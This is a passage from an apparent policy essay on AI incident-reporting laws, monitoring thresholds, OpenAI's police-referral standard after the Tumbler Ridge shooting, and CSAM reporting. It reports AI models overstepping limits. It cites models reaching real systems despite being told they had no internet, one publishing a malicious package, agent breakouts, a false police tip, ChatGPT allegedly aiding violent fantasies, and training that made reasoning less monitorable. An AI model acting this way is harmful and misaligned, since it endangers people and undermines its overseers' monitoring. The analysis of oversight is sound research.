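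The October statement appears to have little legal force. President Trump had created the task force only five days earlier, to coordinate policy and make recommendations within 120 days. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On October 17 its chairman, Jay Clayton, was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk. On November 4 its vice chair, Emil Michael, said the government would set out within "the next week or two" which laws apply to AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A company that ignored the October statement would risk the government's displeasure, and perhaps an investigation under an existing law, but not a fine for breaking a reporting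 rule.

The episode also shows how reporting can hurt the company that does it. Anthropic itself told the State Department about the visa applications. Within days, the task force's leaders had warned the industry that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Clayton was citing Anthropic on television as a reason for mandatory rules. Arnold and Llerena had predicted in July that companies that volunteered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones as long as reporting stayed almost entirely voluntary.

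Michael's job is to build a system that warns the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk a model out of its safety rules). By mid-November he had reported progress on national standards for incident reports. Such a system could in principle accept automated alerts, but the published plans describe events that companies would flag themselves.

Voluntary federal guidance now comes a little closer to covering alerts. On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published ten practices for training and testing AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains two terms the guidance introduced. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable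 or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The agencies offer channels for sharing information about both.

Near-misses are far more common than disasters, so the government would learn much more from reports of them. But a person still has to judge whether an alert was a near-miss. If an agent triggers a monitor by trying to open a blocked website, it may have been about to cause trouble, or it may have merely followed a dead link. The guidance also asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and write up root causes. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid write-up could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

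### When the clock starts

Another of Anthropic's October disclosures shows why it matters whether a reporting deadline runs from an incident or from its discovery. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but nearly all of that time had passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

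The false tip injured nobody, so it probably fell outside SB 53. If the law had covered it, Anthropic could easily have met the 15-day deadline, because the 15 days start when a developer "discovers" an incident. The two months before Anthropic discovered the tip would not have counted. If Anthropic had never discovered it, the 15 days would never have started, so a company can meet this deadline even if its monitors miss incidents.

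New York's RAISE Act has the shorter deadline and stricter wording about when it begins. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) highlights the act's "reasonable belief" standard as a difference between the laws. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient to support a reasonable belief that one has. Suppose an engineer reads logs on a Monday that plainly show a reportable deception, and the company's safety committee plans to rule on the matter three weeks later. The company would have until Thursday to report it under the New York rule, but could wait for the committee if only a formal determination counted.

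But a company still has to learn the facts. A single alert would rarely be enough, because most alerts are false alarms, though it might be if nine in ten of the monitor's alerts were right. The New York rule could therefore give a developer a reason to leave alerts unread, or to avoid monitors so accurate that a court would treat an alert as knowledge.

Lawmakers could instead count the reporting deadline from the incident itself, but this would discourage companies from searching old records. Suppose a developer's models caused ten reportable incidents last summer that nobody noticed, and outsiders will eventually discover one. Suppose also that each late report brings a $1 million fine, the maximum in California. If the deadline ran from the incident, a developer that searched its logs and reported all ten would owe $10 million, while one that never searched would owe $1 million. If the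 deadline runs from discovery, neither owes anything as long as it reports promptly. The discovery rule therefore removes the penalty for searching late but doesn't reward searching, and a developer that searches still has to deal with the consequences of ten reports instead of one.

A third possibility is to start the reporting period when a competent monitor would have found the incident. A developer would then be late if it never searched, but not if it monitored properly and missed the incident. A court would have to know what competent monitoring is, as it would under Arlen and Kraakman's rule for corporate crime.

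American securities law has a similar weakness. According to CNA, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, so the deadline depends on when the company makes that decision.

### Reports that depend on a risk assessment

Arnold and Llerena identify a related problem with requiring companies to report risk assessment results. If a company must report only what it finds, and no law sets minimum requirements for the assessment, the company has an incentive to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously.

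Both state laws have a provision that could work this way. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, often before release. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the same duty in New York. One developer might spend eight weeks testing whether its agents could escape oversight and find three weaknesses, while a competitor asks an analyst for a two-page memo and the analyst finds none. If both send in their summaries on time, the first developer will have told the state about three weaknesses that it may later have to explain, and the competitor will look safer.

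A large developer in California couldn't easily skip assessments, because it must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk and can be fined for not following it. The pressure is therefore more likely to affect how well the developer does the assessments than whether it does them.

The remedy that Arnold and Llerena propose is to require developers to share information about unreleased models and to set minimum requirements, so that a company can't escape the duty by looking less closely. They would combine this with measures that make reporting cheaper:

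- Companies could combine and anonymize their reports, so that nobody is punished for uncovering a problem.
- Most reports could follow a regular schedule, which would also relieve the pressure to rush assessments before a product launch.
- During an emergency, a company could send a simple notice and provide the details once the problem was under control.
- Clear confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets.

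The minimum requirements matter most here because they apply even to a company that would prefer not to know about dangers. But a company could meet them and still neglect every danger they leave out. Anonymity may offer little protection with so few frontier developers, since a regulator that reads about an escape from a very large training run could probably guess whose it was. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have investigative powers, because the current reports contain too little detail to be useful. Those powers would make each report more valuable to the government but also more burdensome for the company. In the threshold model, anonymity lowers K and investigation raises it, so their combined effect on monitoring depends on how often agencies investigate.

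### Monitoring after the 2026 incidents

Public evidence from the second half of 2026 mostly suggests that companies kept looking for problems despite legal and political trouble. Anthropic's October disclosures covered actions its models had taken in May, July and August. It found the false police tip about two months after the event, so it was evidently still looking for old problems, although the delay also means that its monitors had missed the tip or that nobody had followed up an alert. Anthropic had earlier disclosed four incidents in which models reached real systems during security exercises after being told that they had no internet access. *Deviant Machines* reports that in one of these incidents, a model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed.

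The evidence on OpenAI is more mixed. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the July breach on July 16, and OpenAI revealed its own role five days later. Arnold and Llerena asked at the time how OpenAI had detected the breach, whether its monitoring had identified the problem and whether it had seen similar incidents before. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other companies then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they occurred and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. *Deviant Machines* quotes OpenAI's statement that it does not believe the industry has "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing at full speed for much longer.

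On September 29, both companies and four others also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's commitments, including internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that monitoring and detection work, and an external auditor. The Czech news article *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the companies later promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and to convene an independent oversight committee by January 31, 2027.

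However, disclosures and promises are weak measures of monitoring. A company that discloses more incidents may be searching harder, or its models may be misbehaving more often. Comparing the share of agent activity that monitors score, and their thresholds, before and after July would measure monitoring directly. The cases that outsiders found first do little to test Lior's prediction, because no law required developers to send alerts anywhere. Some of these cases predate the July scandal, so they are better evidence that monitoring was already incomplete.

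Even a clear increase in monitoring would not refute the argument that external routing discourages it, because hostile publicity and worried customers made catching a rogue agent more valuable to the companies. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors dislike learning about such incidents from anyone but the company. In the earlier worked example, routing raised the developer's threshold from 2.04 to 2.88. If a scandal increased the value of a catch from $100,000 to about $560,000, the threshold would return to 2.04 despite the costs of routing. An observer who saw only the threshold would conclude that routing had no effect, although the developer would have monitored more without it.

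On December 3, the Justice Department added to the pressure by announcing guidance on how to judge the compliance programs of companies that build or use AI. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance emphasizes ongoing monitoring and independent testing but creates no new crime. If prosecutors are more lenient with companies that monitor well, that will offset some of the legal risk of finding problems. But the legal risk of monitoring could increase if a 2015 law that protects companies from wiretapping claims over defensive monitoring expires. CNA reported in November that the law was due to expire in December.

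The reporting laws won't soon provide a clear test of whether sending alerts to regulators discourages monitoring. By January 1, 2027, California's emergency office must send the legislature its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report will include the number of incidents, but not how many alerts the companies raised or ignored. Nearly all the leading American developers are subject to the same state laws, so there is no obvious group of similar companies to compare them with.

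A developer could also reduce its alerts by training its model not to set off the monitors. At best, this would make the model behave better. But *Deviant Machines* cites experiments in which penalizing a model for its visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. If every alert went to a regulator, the developer would have a stronger reason to train the model this way, and an inspector who checked only the monitors and their settings would find them unchanged.

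## Chatbot conversations flagged for violence: OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitors raised alerts about a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had spent several days describing gun violence to the chatbot. Eight months later the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned her account but had not told the police. The case shows how a company treats alerts when it alone decides which ones to pass on, and how having noticed something can hurt the company. Because no law required OpenAI to tell the police, the case can't show how a duty to report affects monitoring.

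### The alert, the ban and the second account

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Several who had reviewed the messages wanted to call, but the company's leaders decided against it, as Dupré recounts in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*. OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only about an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, the company says it saw no credible or imminent planning. It set a high threshold because it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes, according to Israel National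 News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named her as the shooter, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, November 2026) describes a media report alleging that ChatGPT advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If the report is true and the chats came after the June ban, they were presumably on the second account, and either the monitors missed them or nobody acted on the alerts.

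On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five students and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after the attack.

The June monitor worked, and people read what it found. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* quotes Marc Miller, the Canadian minister who later introduced a bill on chatbots, as saying that OpenAI "made an egregious human error". External routing would have bypassed that error, because the alerts would have left the company before the debate began. The police also had information that OpenAI lacked. Local officers had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms from it. If the alerts had gone to the police, an officer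 who compared them with that history might have seen a danger that OpenAI's reviewers could not. This is a strong argument for routing, although the officer would have had to find her alerts among those of every other user who had written about guns.

It is hard to say how bad the decision looked at the time. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* noted in February that OpenAI had not shown the June conversations to the public or the Canadian government.

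### The referral standard moved

OpenAI has alert thresholds and a separate referral standard, which reviewers use to decide whether to tell the police. Only the referral standard is known to have changed.

In September 2025, Mint's *Think twice before typing!* described OpenAI's published rule, under which reviewers who found an imminent threat to others might alert the authorities, but threats of self-harm would not go to the police. On February 26, 2026, sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president Ann O'Leary wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had already made the standard more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer an account. Malay Mail's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026) quotes her as writing that, under the new rule, OpenAI would refer the June account to the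 police "if it were discovered today". The company's April 2026 account of its policy still uses the phrase "imminent and credible", so the change was in how much evidence reviewers need before they apply it.

O'Leary said the change was made "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when and got no answer. If she was right, the change came before the shooting, so the scandal cannot have caused it. It would also mean that the new standard was in force for some time while OpenAI had the June account on record, and evidently nobody went back to apply the standard to it. In March, CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reported a request that OpenAI review its previously flagged cases and make sure they reached the RCMP.

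That request points to a risk the threshold model leaves out. Each time a company loosens its referral standard, the alerts it has kept become a backlog of people it might have reported but didn't. A company that had deleted its alerts, or never raised any, would have no backlog to explain.

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that OpenAI's changes would lead to more users being wrongly flagged. A looser referral standard by itself would send more of the users already flagged to the police, which is worse for those users but adds no alerts. For Leyton-Brown's prediction to come true, OpenAI would also have to lower its alert threshold or add monitors. OpenAI said in April that it had improved how ChatGPT recognizes warning signs that build up over long conversations, but it gave no figures, and better recognition could mean more alerts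 or fewer.

The number of referrals is a poor guide to how closely a company monitors conversations, because the company can change its alert threshold and its referral standard separately. Suppose a monitor raises 10,000 alerts a month and reviewers refer 20 users to the police. The company loosens its referral standard, and the same alerts now lead to 60 referrals. It then raises the alert threshold, which cuts alerts to 5,000, and ten of the 60 cases are no longer flagged for review. Referrals have still risen from 20 to 50, although reviewers now receive half as many alerts.

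### Two hundred referrals and no baseline

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo, in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals rose after the standard changed. The company also did not say which countries' police received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, or how many led to arrests.

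OpenAI's other published counts can't supply the missing baseline because they cover governments' requests for information from OpenAI. The company's report for the second half of 2025 lists 224 requests for account data other than content, 75 for content and 10 emergency requests. In the first half of 2026 the figures were 620, 146 and 28, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Some of the growth may come from police following up on referrals, but the figures don't separate those requests from the rest.

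OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it cites two news reports. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was released with an electronic bracelet on August 13 after 54 days in custody. That puts his arrest around June 20, so this referral cannot be one of the 200.

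The farmer's lawyer says his client is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer typed. If so, even a referral that people had reviewed left out ChatGPT's half of the conversation. An unreviewed alert might include even less, depending on what the law required companies to attach.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. The first will cover July to December 2026, after the standard changed, so it is unlikely to include a comparison with the earlier period. The company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

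### Alerts as evidence

Jonathan Gavalas's father filed the wrongful death suit against Google on March 4, 2026. Most of it concerns Google's design of Gemini and its alleged failure to warn users. Lior focuses instead on the 38 alleged flags for sensitive content. According to the complaint, Google left the account open even after Gavalas uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying and declaring his love for the chatbot. Lior's article, published seven weeks after the filing, mentions no ruling on these allegations.

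In a negligence case, much depends on what the defendant knew or should have known. The flags let the father's lawyers argue that Google's software detected his son's state on 38 dated occasions, rather than only that Google ought to have noticed it from the conversations. The number is persuasive partly because it doesn't show what each alert meant. A flag for sensitive content might be a sign of a man in crisis or a routine match on a picture of a knife. A less sensitive monitor might have flagged the same conversations four times, which would have weakened the complaint even though Gavalas was in just as much danger.

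The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have more evidence to use, because OpenAI's employees read the messages and argued about them. Seven lawsuits from victims' families became public in April 2026. British Columbia sued in California in September, alleging that OpenAI failed to warn the police after flagging the conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province wants OpenAI to release the chat logs and to pay for mental health services and for rebuilding the demolished school, according to the French article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

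Switching off a monitor wouldn't delete users' conversations. After a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, The Florida Phoenix obtained extensive logs of the suspect's exchanges with ChatGPT, and Florida opened a criminal investigation into the chatbot's role. Those logs show what the suspect wrote and how ChatGPT answered, whether or not a monitor flagged them. Alerts add proof of what the company had noticed, which can matter a great deal in court, so a cautious company might conclude that unread alerts are safer than alerts that staff have debated. But even a company without alerts would still have to explain the conversations.

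Good records can also protect a company. If a court asked only whether OpenAI had applied a reasonable policy honestly, notes of the June debate might be its best defense. But the lawsuits are about whether OpenAI should have called the police, and the fact that some employees wanted to call supports the plaintiffs.

### Publishing the standard instead of widening it

Ministers responded to the scandal by threatening to regulate. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa, argued that the real failure was that a minister had to summon executives to Ottawa to learn OpenAI's policy, and that the government was about to fix the wrong problem. He would make companies publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their disclosures to police. If the standards then looked too strict, the government could develop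 uniform ones.

He opposes simply lowering the threshold for police reports, because users could be investigated over private writing and the same reasoning would apply to e-mails, text messages and documents stored online. He accepts that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better than only banning her, but he would judge a company by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on June 10, 2026, takes much the same approach to police referral. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the operator of a regulated chatbot would have to publish a "digital safety plan" that includes its criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the police of content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious bodily harm. The plan would also have to include statistics on the notifications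 made. The words "if any" imply that an operator with no such criteria could comply by saying so. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

The bill would not require operators to search proactively for harmful content, though regulations could require technology that stops people from uploading child sexual abuse material. Another clause comes close to requiring monitoring. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person can respond. The operator would therefore need software that checks what users type for such messages, but would not have to tell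 the police when it finds one.

In the threshold model, this arrangement encourages operators to make their monitors sensitive, because missing a threat may break the law, while interrupting a novelist only annoys a customer. False alarms burden users instead of the police.

The penalties are large, but none applies specifically to failing to refer a dangerous user. The Commission could penalize an operator that breaks the Act by up to C$10 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For an operator with revenue of C$20 billion, the maximum would be C$600 million. Offenses such as defying a Commission order or making false statements carry fines of up to C$20 million or 5 percent of revenue. An operator can defend itself by showing that it took due care.

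C-34 would also let the Commission give accredited researchers access to the data behind the safety plans. If those data included alert logs, the researchers could compare alerts with referrals, but they could not study alerts that a company never raised.

None of this is close to taking effect. In June, officials told reporters that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, which would mean late 2028. MPs debated the bill in October, and the House of Commons heritage committee then planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November, according to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). By December 5 the committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The arguments there were mainly about banning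 under-16s from social media and how to define hate speech.

A proposal from New York University's Center on Tech Policy would go further than C-34 by requiring chatbot companies to publish and follow an escalation policy for violence. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarizes the plan. After human review, companies would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities. They could decide how to handle content that was worrying but not clearly illegal, and might direct some users in crisis to 988, the American crisis line. Companies would have no general duty to monitor, but they would be accountable for carrying out their policies in good faith.

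This would reduce the legal risk of having alerts, since a company that followed its policy and still made a wrong call would have a defense. But the June 2025 account would probably have fallen into the discretionary category, because OpenAI had found no imminent planning and "specific" is stricter than any term in its current standard. The plan also leaves a gap in monitoring, since a company with an excellent escalation policy and hardly any monitors could follow the policy and refer nobody. C-34's interruption rule addresses that problem better, although it doesn't cover what should happen after the chatbot has interrupted.

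### More monitoring so far, and perhaps more reporting

OpenAI has not visibly reduced its monitoring since the shooting. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, the company announced on October 30, 2026, that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that it might suspend accounts after several such endings. It also plans to tell parents when it suspends a teenager's account for this reason. These measures require OpenAI to detect more, or at least to do more with what its monitors detect. Coverage is still patchy. The same article cites a study by the nonprofit Common Sense Media that found ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers' accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

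The record fits Diab's prediction of over-reporting better than Lior's of less monitoring, but it shows only a move in that direction. The referral standard is looser, and the legal pressure favors reporting. Families and a province have sued OpenAI for staying silent, while a mistaken referral mainly harms the person the police visit. These conditions encourage defensive reporting even without a duty to report. Whether OpenAI has reached that point is unknown, because it has not published the share of referrals on which the police could act. The volume is still small, at 200 referrals a quarter, or about two a day. By comparison, there were roughly 700 reports a day of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, which American law requires companies to report once they find it.

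The evidence against Lior's prediction is weaker than it looks, because it comes from OpenAI, which ministers, reporters and plaintiffs were all watching. OpenAI would have taken an enormous risk by cutting back its monitoring of violent conversations in 2026. A smaller chatbot company that read about the dozen employees and the 38 flags may have decided to monitor less. That decision would not show up in referral counts, and the public would probably learn of it only if one of the company's users hurt somebody and the chat logs came out.

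## Child sexual abuse images: a duty to report without a duty to look

No law required OpenAI to tell the police about violent conversations, but American law requires internet companies to report sexual images of children. Companies send the reports to the CyberTipline at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established, which passes them to police in the United States and abroad. Companies must report the abuse they know about, but they don't have to look for it. An AI law would have the same structure if it required developers to send their alerts to regulators but didn't require them to run monitors.

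### What the law asks of companies

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a company to report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. The section explicitly does not require companies to monitor users or search their files. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the reporting duty to online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. It also raised the maximum fine for a first knowing failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones. Repeat failures can cost larger services $1 million and smaller ones $850,000, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal statutes. A company that files a report must preserve the material for a year.

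Section 2258B bars lawsuits and prosecutions against a company for the act of reporting or preserving material, unless the company acted maliciously, recklessly or for an unrelated purpose. A user whose holiday photographs were reported by mistake would therefore have trouble suing the company.

In the threshold model, these rules keep both k and K low. Nobody fines a company for a mistaken report, and a correct one usually exposes a crime by a user rather than by the company. A company that scans and misses an image has no actual knowledge of it, so this law doesn't penalize the miss either. The fine applies only to a company that finds an image and doesn't report it. Companies that scan will probably report nearly everything they find, and those that don't want the work will probably avoid it lawfully by not scanning.

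The analogy with external routing is imperfect because the duty to report depends on what the company knows. The software that scans for CSAM is a monitor, and each match is an alert. If no employee has opened the file, lawyers can argue about whether the company "knows" about the material. Some companies report such matches anyway, which is very close to routing raw alerts.

### Apple's 267 reports

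Companies differ widely in how much they report. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 2,000 companies had registered to send reports, but only about 300 sent any, and five companies sent over three-quarters of the total. Meta sent nearly 11 million.

Apple is the best-known company at the other extreme. The West Virginia Attorney General (2026), who is suing Apple over abuse images on its iCloud storage service, compares the number of reports Apple made in 2023 with the numbers from Google and Meta. Engadget's *Apple accused of underreporting suspected CSAM on its platforms* adds several other companies to the comparison.

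| Company | Main services | Reports in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Devices, messaging, cloud storage | 267 |
| Xbox | Games | 1,537 |
| PlayStation | Games | 3,974 |
| TikTok | Short videos | 590,376 |
| X | Social network | 597,087 |
| Snapchat | Messaging | 713,055 |
| Google | Search, email, video, cloud storage | 1.47 million |
| Meta | Social networks, messaging | 30.6 million |

Some of the variation comes from how companies count. Meta (2026) told the Senate in a letter that it began grouping copies of the same viral image into a single report, which contributed significantly to a drop in its reports in 2024. Its count fell by millions without a matching fall in monitoring. But Google's count would be far higher than Apple's however the reports were grouped.

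Encryption explains part of the gap. Apple can't read messages that only the sender and recipient can decrypt. But WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, encrypts messages this way too and still made nearly 1.4 million reports in 2023, as Tom's Guide's *Apple accused of vastly undercounting child sex abuse images* points out. WhatsApp can examine profile pictures and act on user complaints. And photographs stored in iCloud are fully encrypted only if users turn that option on.

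The type of service also matters, since people share images with strangers more on social networks than in private photo libraries. The two game companies also reported little. But Amazon Photos, a storage service that scans uploads, reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025, according to Amazon. Apple's services also carried such material, despite its low count. The NSPCC, a British child protection charity, found 337 recorded offenses involving Apple services in England and Wales in the year to March 2023, more than Apple reported worldwide in a calendar year.

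It is unclear whether the duty to report led Apple not to scan most of what its customers store. In a February 2020 message that West Virginia cites in its lawsuit against Apple, the company's head of fraud wrote that it had "chosen to not know in enough places where we really cannot say", according to iDrop News' *West Virginia Sues Apple, Alleging iCloud is a ‘Safe Haven’ for CSAM*. The message directly describes deliberate ignorance, but it doesn't mention the duty to report, and a company might choose not to know because of privacy, cost or its reputation.

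Privacy is the explanation with the most support. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs for known abuse images as customers uploaded them to iCloud. Its employees would have reviewed an account after about 30 matches and reported it to NCMEC if the matches were real. Privacy advocates objected that governments could make Apple search for other things, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. The reporting duty was the same in both years. Since Apple was evidently willing to scan and report in 2021, the duty alone can't explain why it doesn't scan.

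### Testing the effect of the duty

Better evidence would come from a change in the duty while services, encryption and privacy policies stayed the same. If companies scanned less for a kind of abuse once they had to report it, the duty would be the likely cause. It would also be evidence of discouragement if a company scanned its customers' files for malware or pirated films but not for abuse images, or if foreign companies outside the American duty scanned more than similar American ones.

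The REPORT Act was close to such a test, and the results mostly go against the argument that reporting duties discourage monitoring. Companies' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*. Reports of online enticement rose 158 percent over the full year. Some of the increase was probably abuse that companies had already been finding and now had to report. But Meta attributes the surge in its own enticement reports partly to the Act, and says it resulted from expanded detection as well as compliance.

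The Act also raised fines, so its effect can't be attributed to the wider duty alone. And the total number of reports can rise even if some companies monitor less. Comparing a company's reports with those the public sends about it can reveal this. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC found that Roblox, a gaming platform, sent far fewer reports of "sadistic online exploitation", in which groups push children into harming themselves, than members of the public sent about Roblox. This suggests a gap in Roblox's monitoring but doesn't show why the gap exists.

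A European rule shows how much the CyberTipline depends on voluntary scanning. In December 2020, a privacy law began to bar online platforms from scanning for CSAM in the European Union. Reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58 percent before lawmakers passed a temporary exemption, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. American companies still had a duty to report, but they found less to report because they were scanning less. The exemption expired on April 3, 2026, so a similar fall may follow.

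### Amazon's million false alarms

Amazon's scanning of AI training data is the closest real example of external routing. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) first reported the scanning on January 29. Amazon had been collecting images and videos from the public web and automatically checking them for known abuse material before training its models. In this method, called hashing, software calculates a short code, or hash, from each file and compares it with the codes of confirmed abuse images. Accepting near matches allows the software to catch cropped or resized copies, but also makes it flag more innocent pictures.

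Amazon told Bloomberg that it did "intentionally use an over-inclusive threshold" and that many of the matches were false, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), The Star's reprint of the investigation. Amazon said it would rather over-report than miss something. In 2025 it sent NCMEC 1,098,047 such reports. People later reviewed them and found that 4,376 were real, or about one in 251, and Amazon retracted the rest.

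Amazon had therefore chosen a very sensitive threshold even though it must report what it finds, which is the opposite of what the discouragement argument predicts. It had little to lose by doing so. It was scanning billions of items, so discarding a million harmless ones barely affected its training data. It spent nothing on triage before reporting, and the reports identified no customer who might complain. Amazon also had reason to keep abuse images out of its models even without a reporting duty. Such a duty need not lead a company to raise its threshold when reporting does it almost no harm. An alert that one of Amazon's own models had attacked another company's systems would harm Amazon far more.

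False alarms brought Amazon under Senate scrutiny in 2026. After Bloomberg's story, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, opened an inquiry into Amazon and seven other companies. Amazon (2026) replied on April 22 that it had added filters that substantially reduce false positives. By August it also had people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon had tried something like external routing, then moved triage back inside the company. The threshold model predicts stricter filtering when k rises, but better filters can also remove false alarms without missing more real images, and Amazon has not said how many real images its new filters miss.

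Amazon's reports were also weak because none contained enough information for police to act on. NCMEC told Grassley that an Amazon representative had described its systems as "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user. Yet Amazon later supplied web addresses for confirmed images where it could, so at least some of the missing information was recoverable. A company can evidently search extensively, keep little of what it finds and still comply with a reporting duty. It is unknown whether Amazon did this to avoid trouble, protect privacy or save effort.

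The raw alerts also misled people who tried to interpret them. After Bloomberg's story, a researcher writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society concluded that all of Amazon's reports had flagged known abuse material. That was a reasonable reading of what was public in January. NCMEC's count of reports related to AI had risen from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025, with about 1.1 million of them coming from Amazon's scanner.

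Other AI developers also scan their training data. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported possible CSAM there. Meta and Anthropic said they search for it too, and Anthropic said it had found nothing to report. None of them has to search, but each must report what it finds, so their scanning also counts against the argument that a duty to report discourages monitoring. But they may search despite that duty because no developer wants to discover that it has trained a model on such images.

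OpenAI also reports what its users upload and request. Its reports rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Wired's article *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). OpenAI discloses that it sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026. Reports rose 79-fold from 2024 to 2025, but the pieces of content in them rose only 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559, because OpenAI had previously put several pieces into each report. The totals also include supplements to earlier reports, and OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image. ChatGPT's growing popularity would account for some of the remaining increase. Nothing in these figures suggests that the duty made OpenAI look less, but we can't tell from them whether OpenAI lowered its thresholds.

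### What NCMEC and the police could use

Defensive reporting, which banks also practice, shifts the work of sorting alerts to whoever receives them. Spending one minute on each of Amazon's false reports would have taken an NCMEC analyst about 18,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work.

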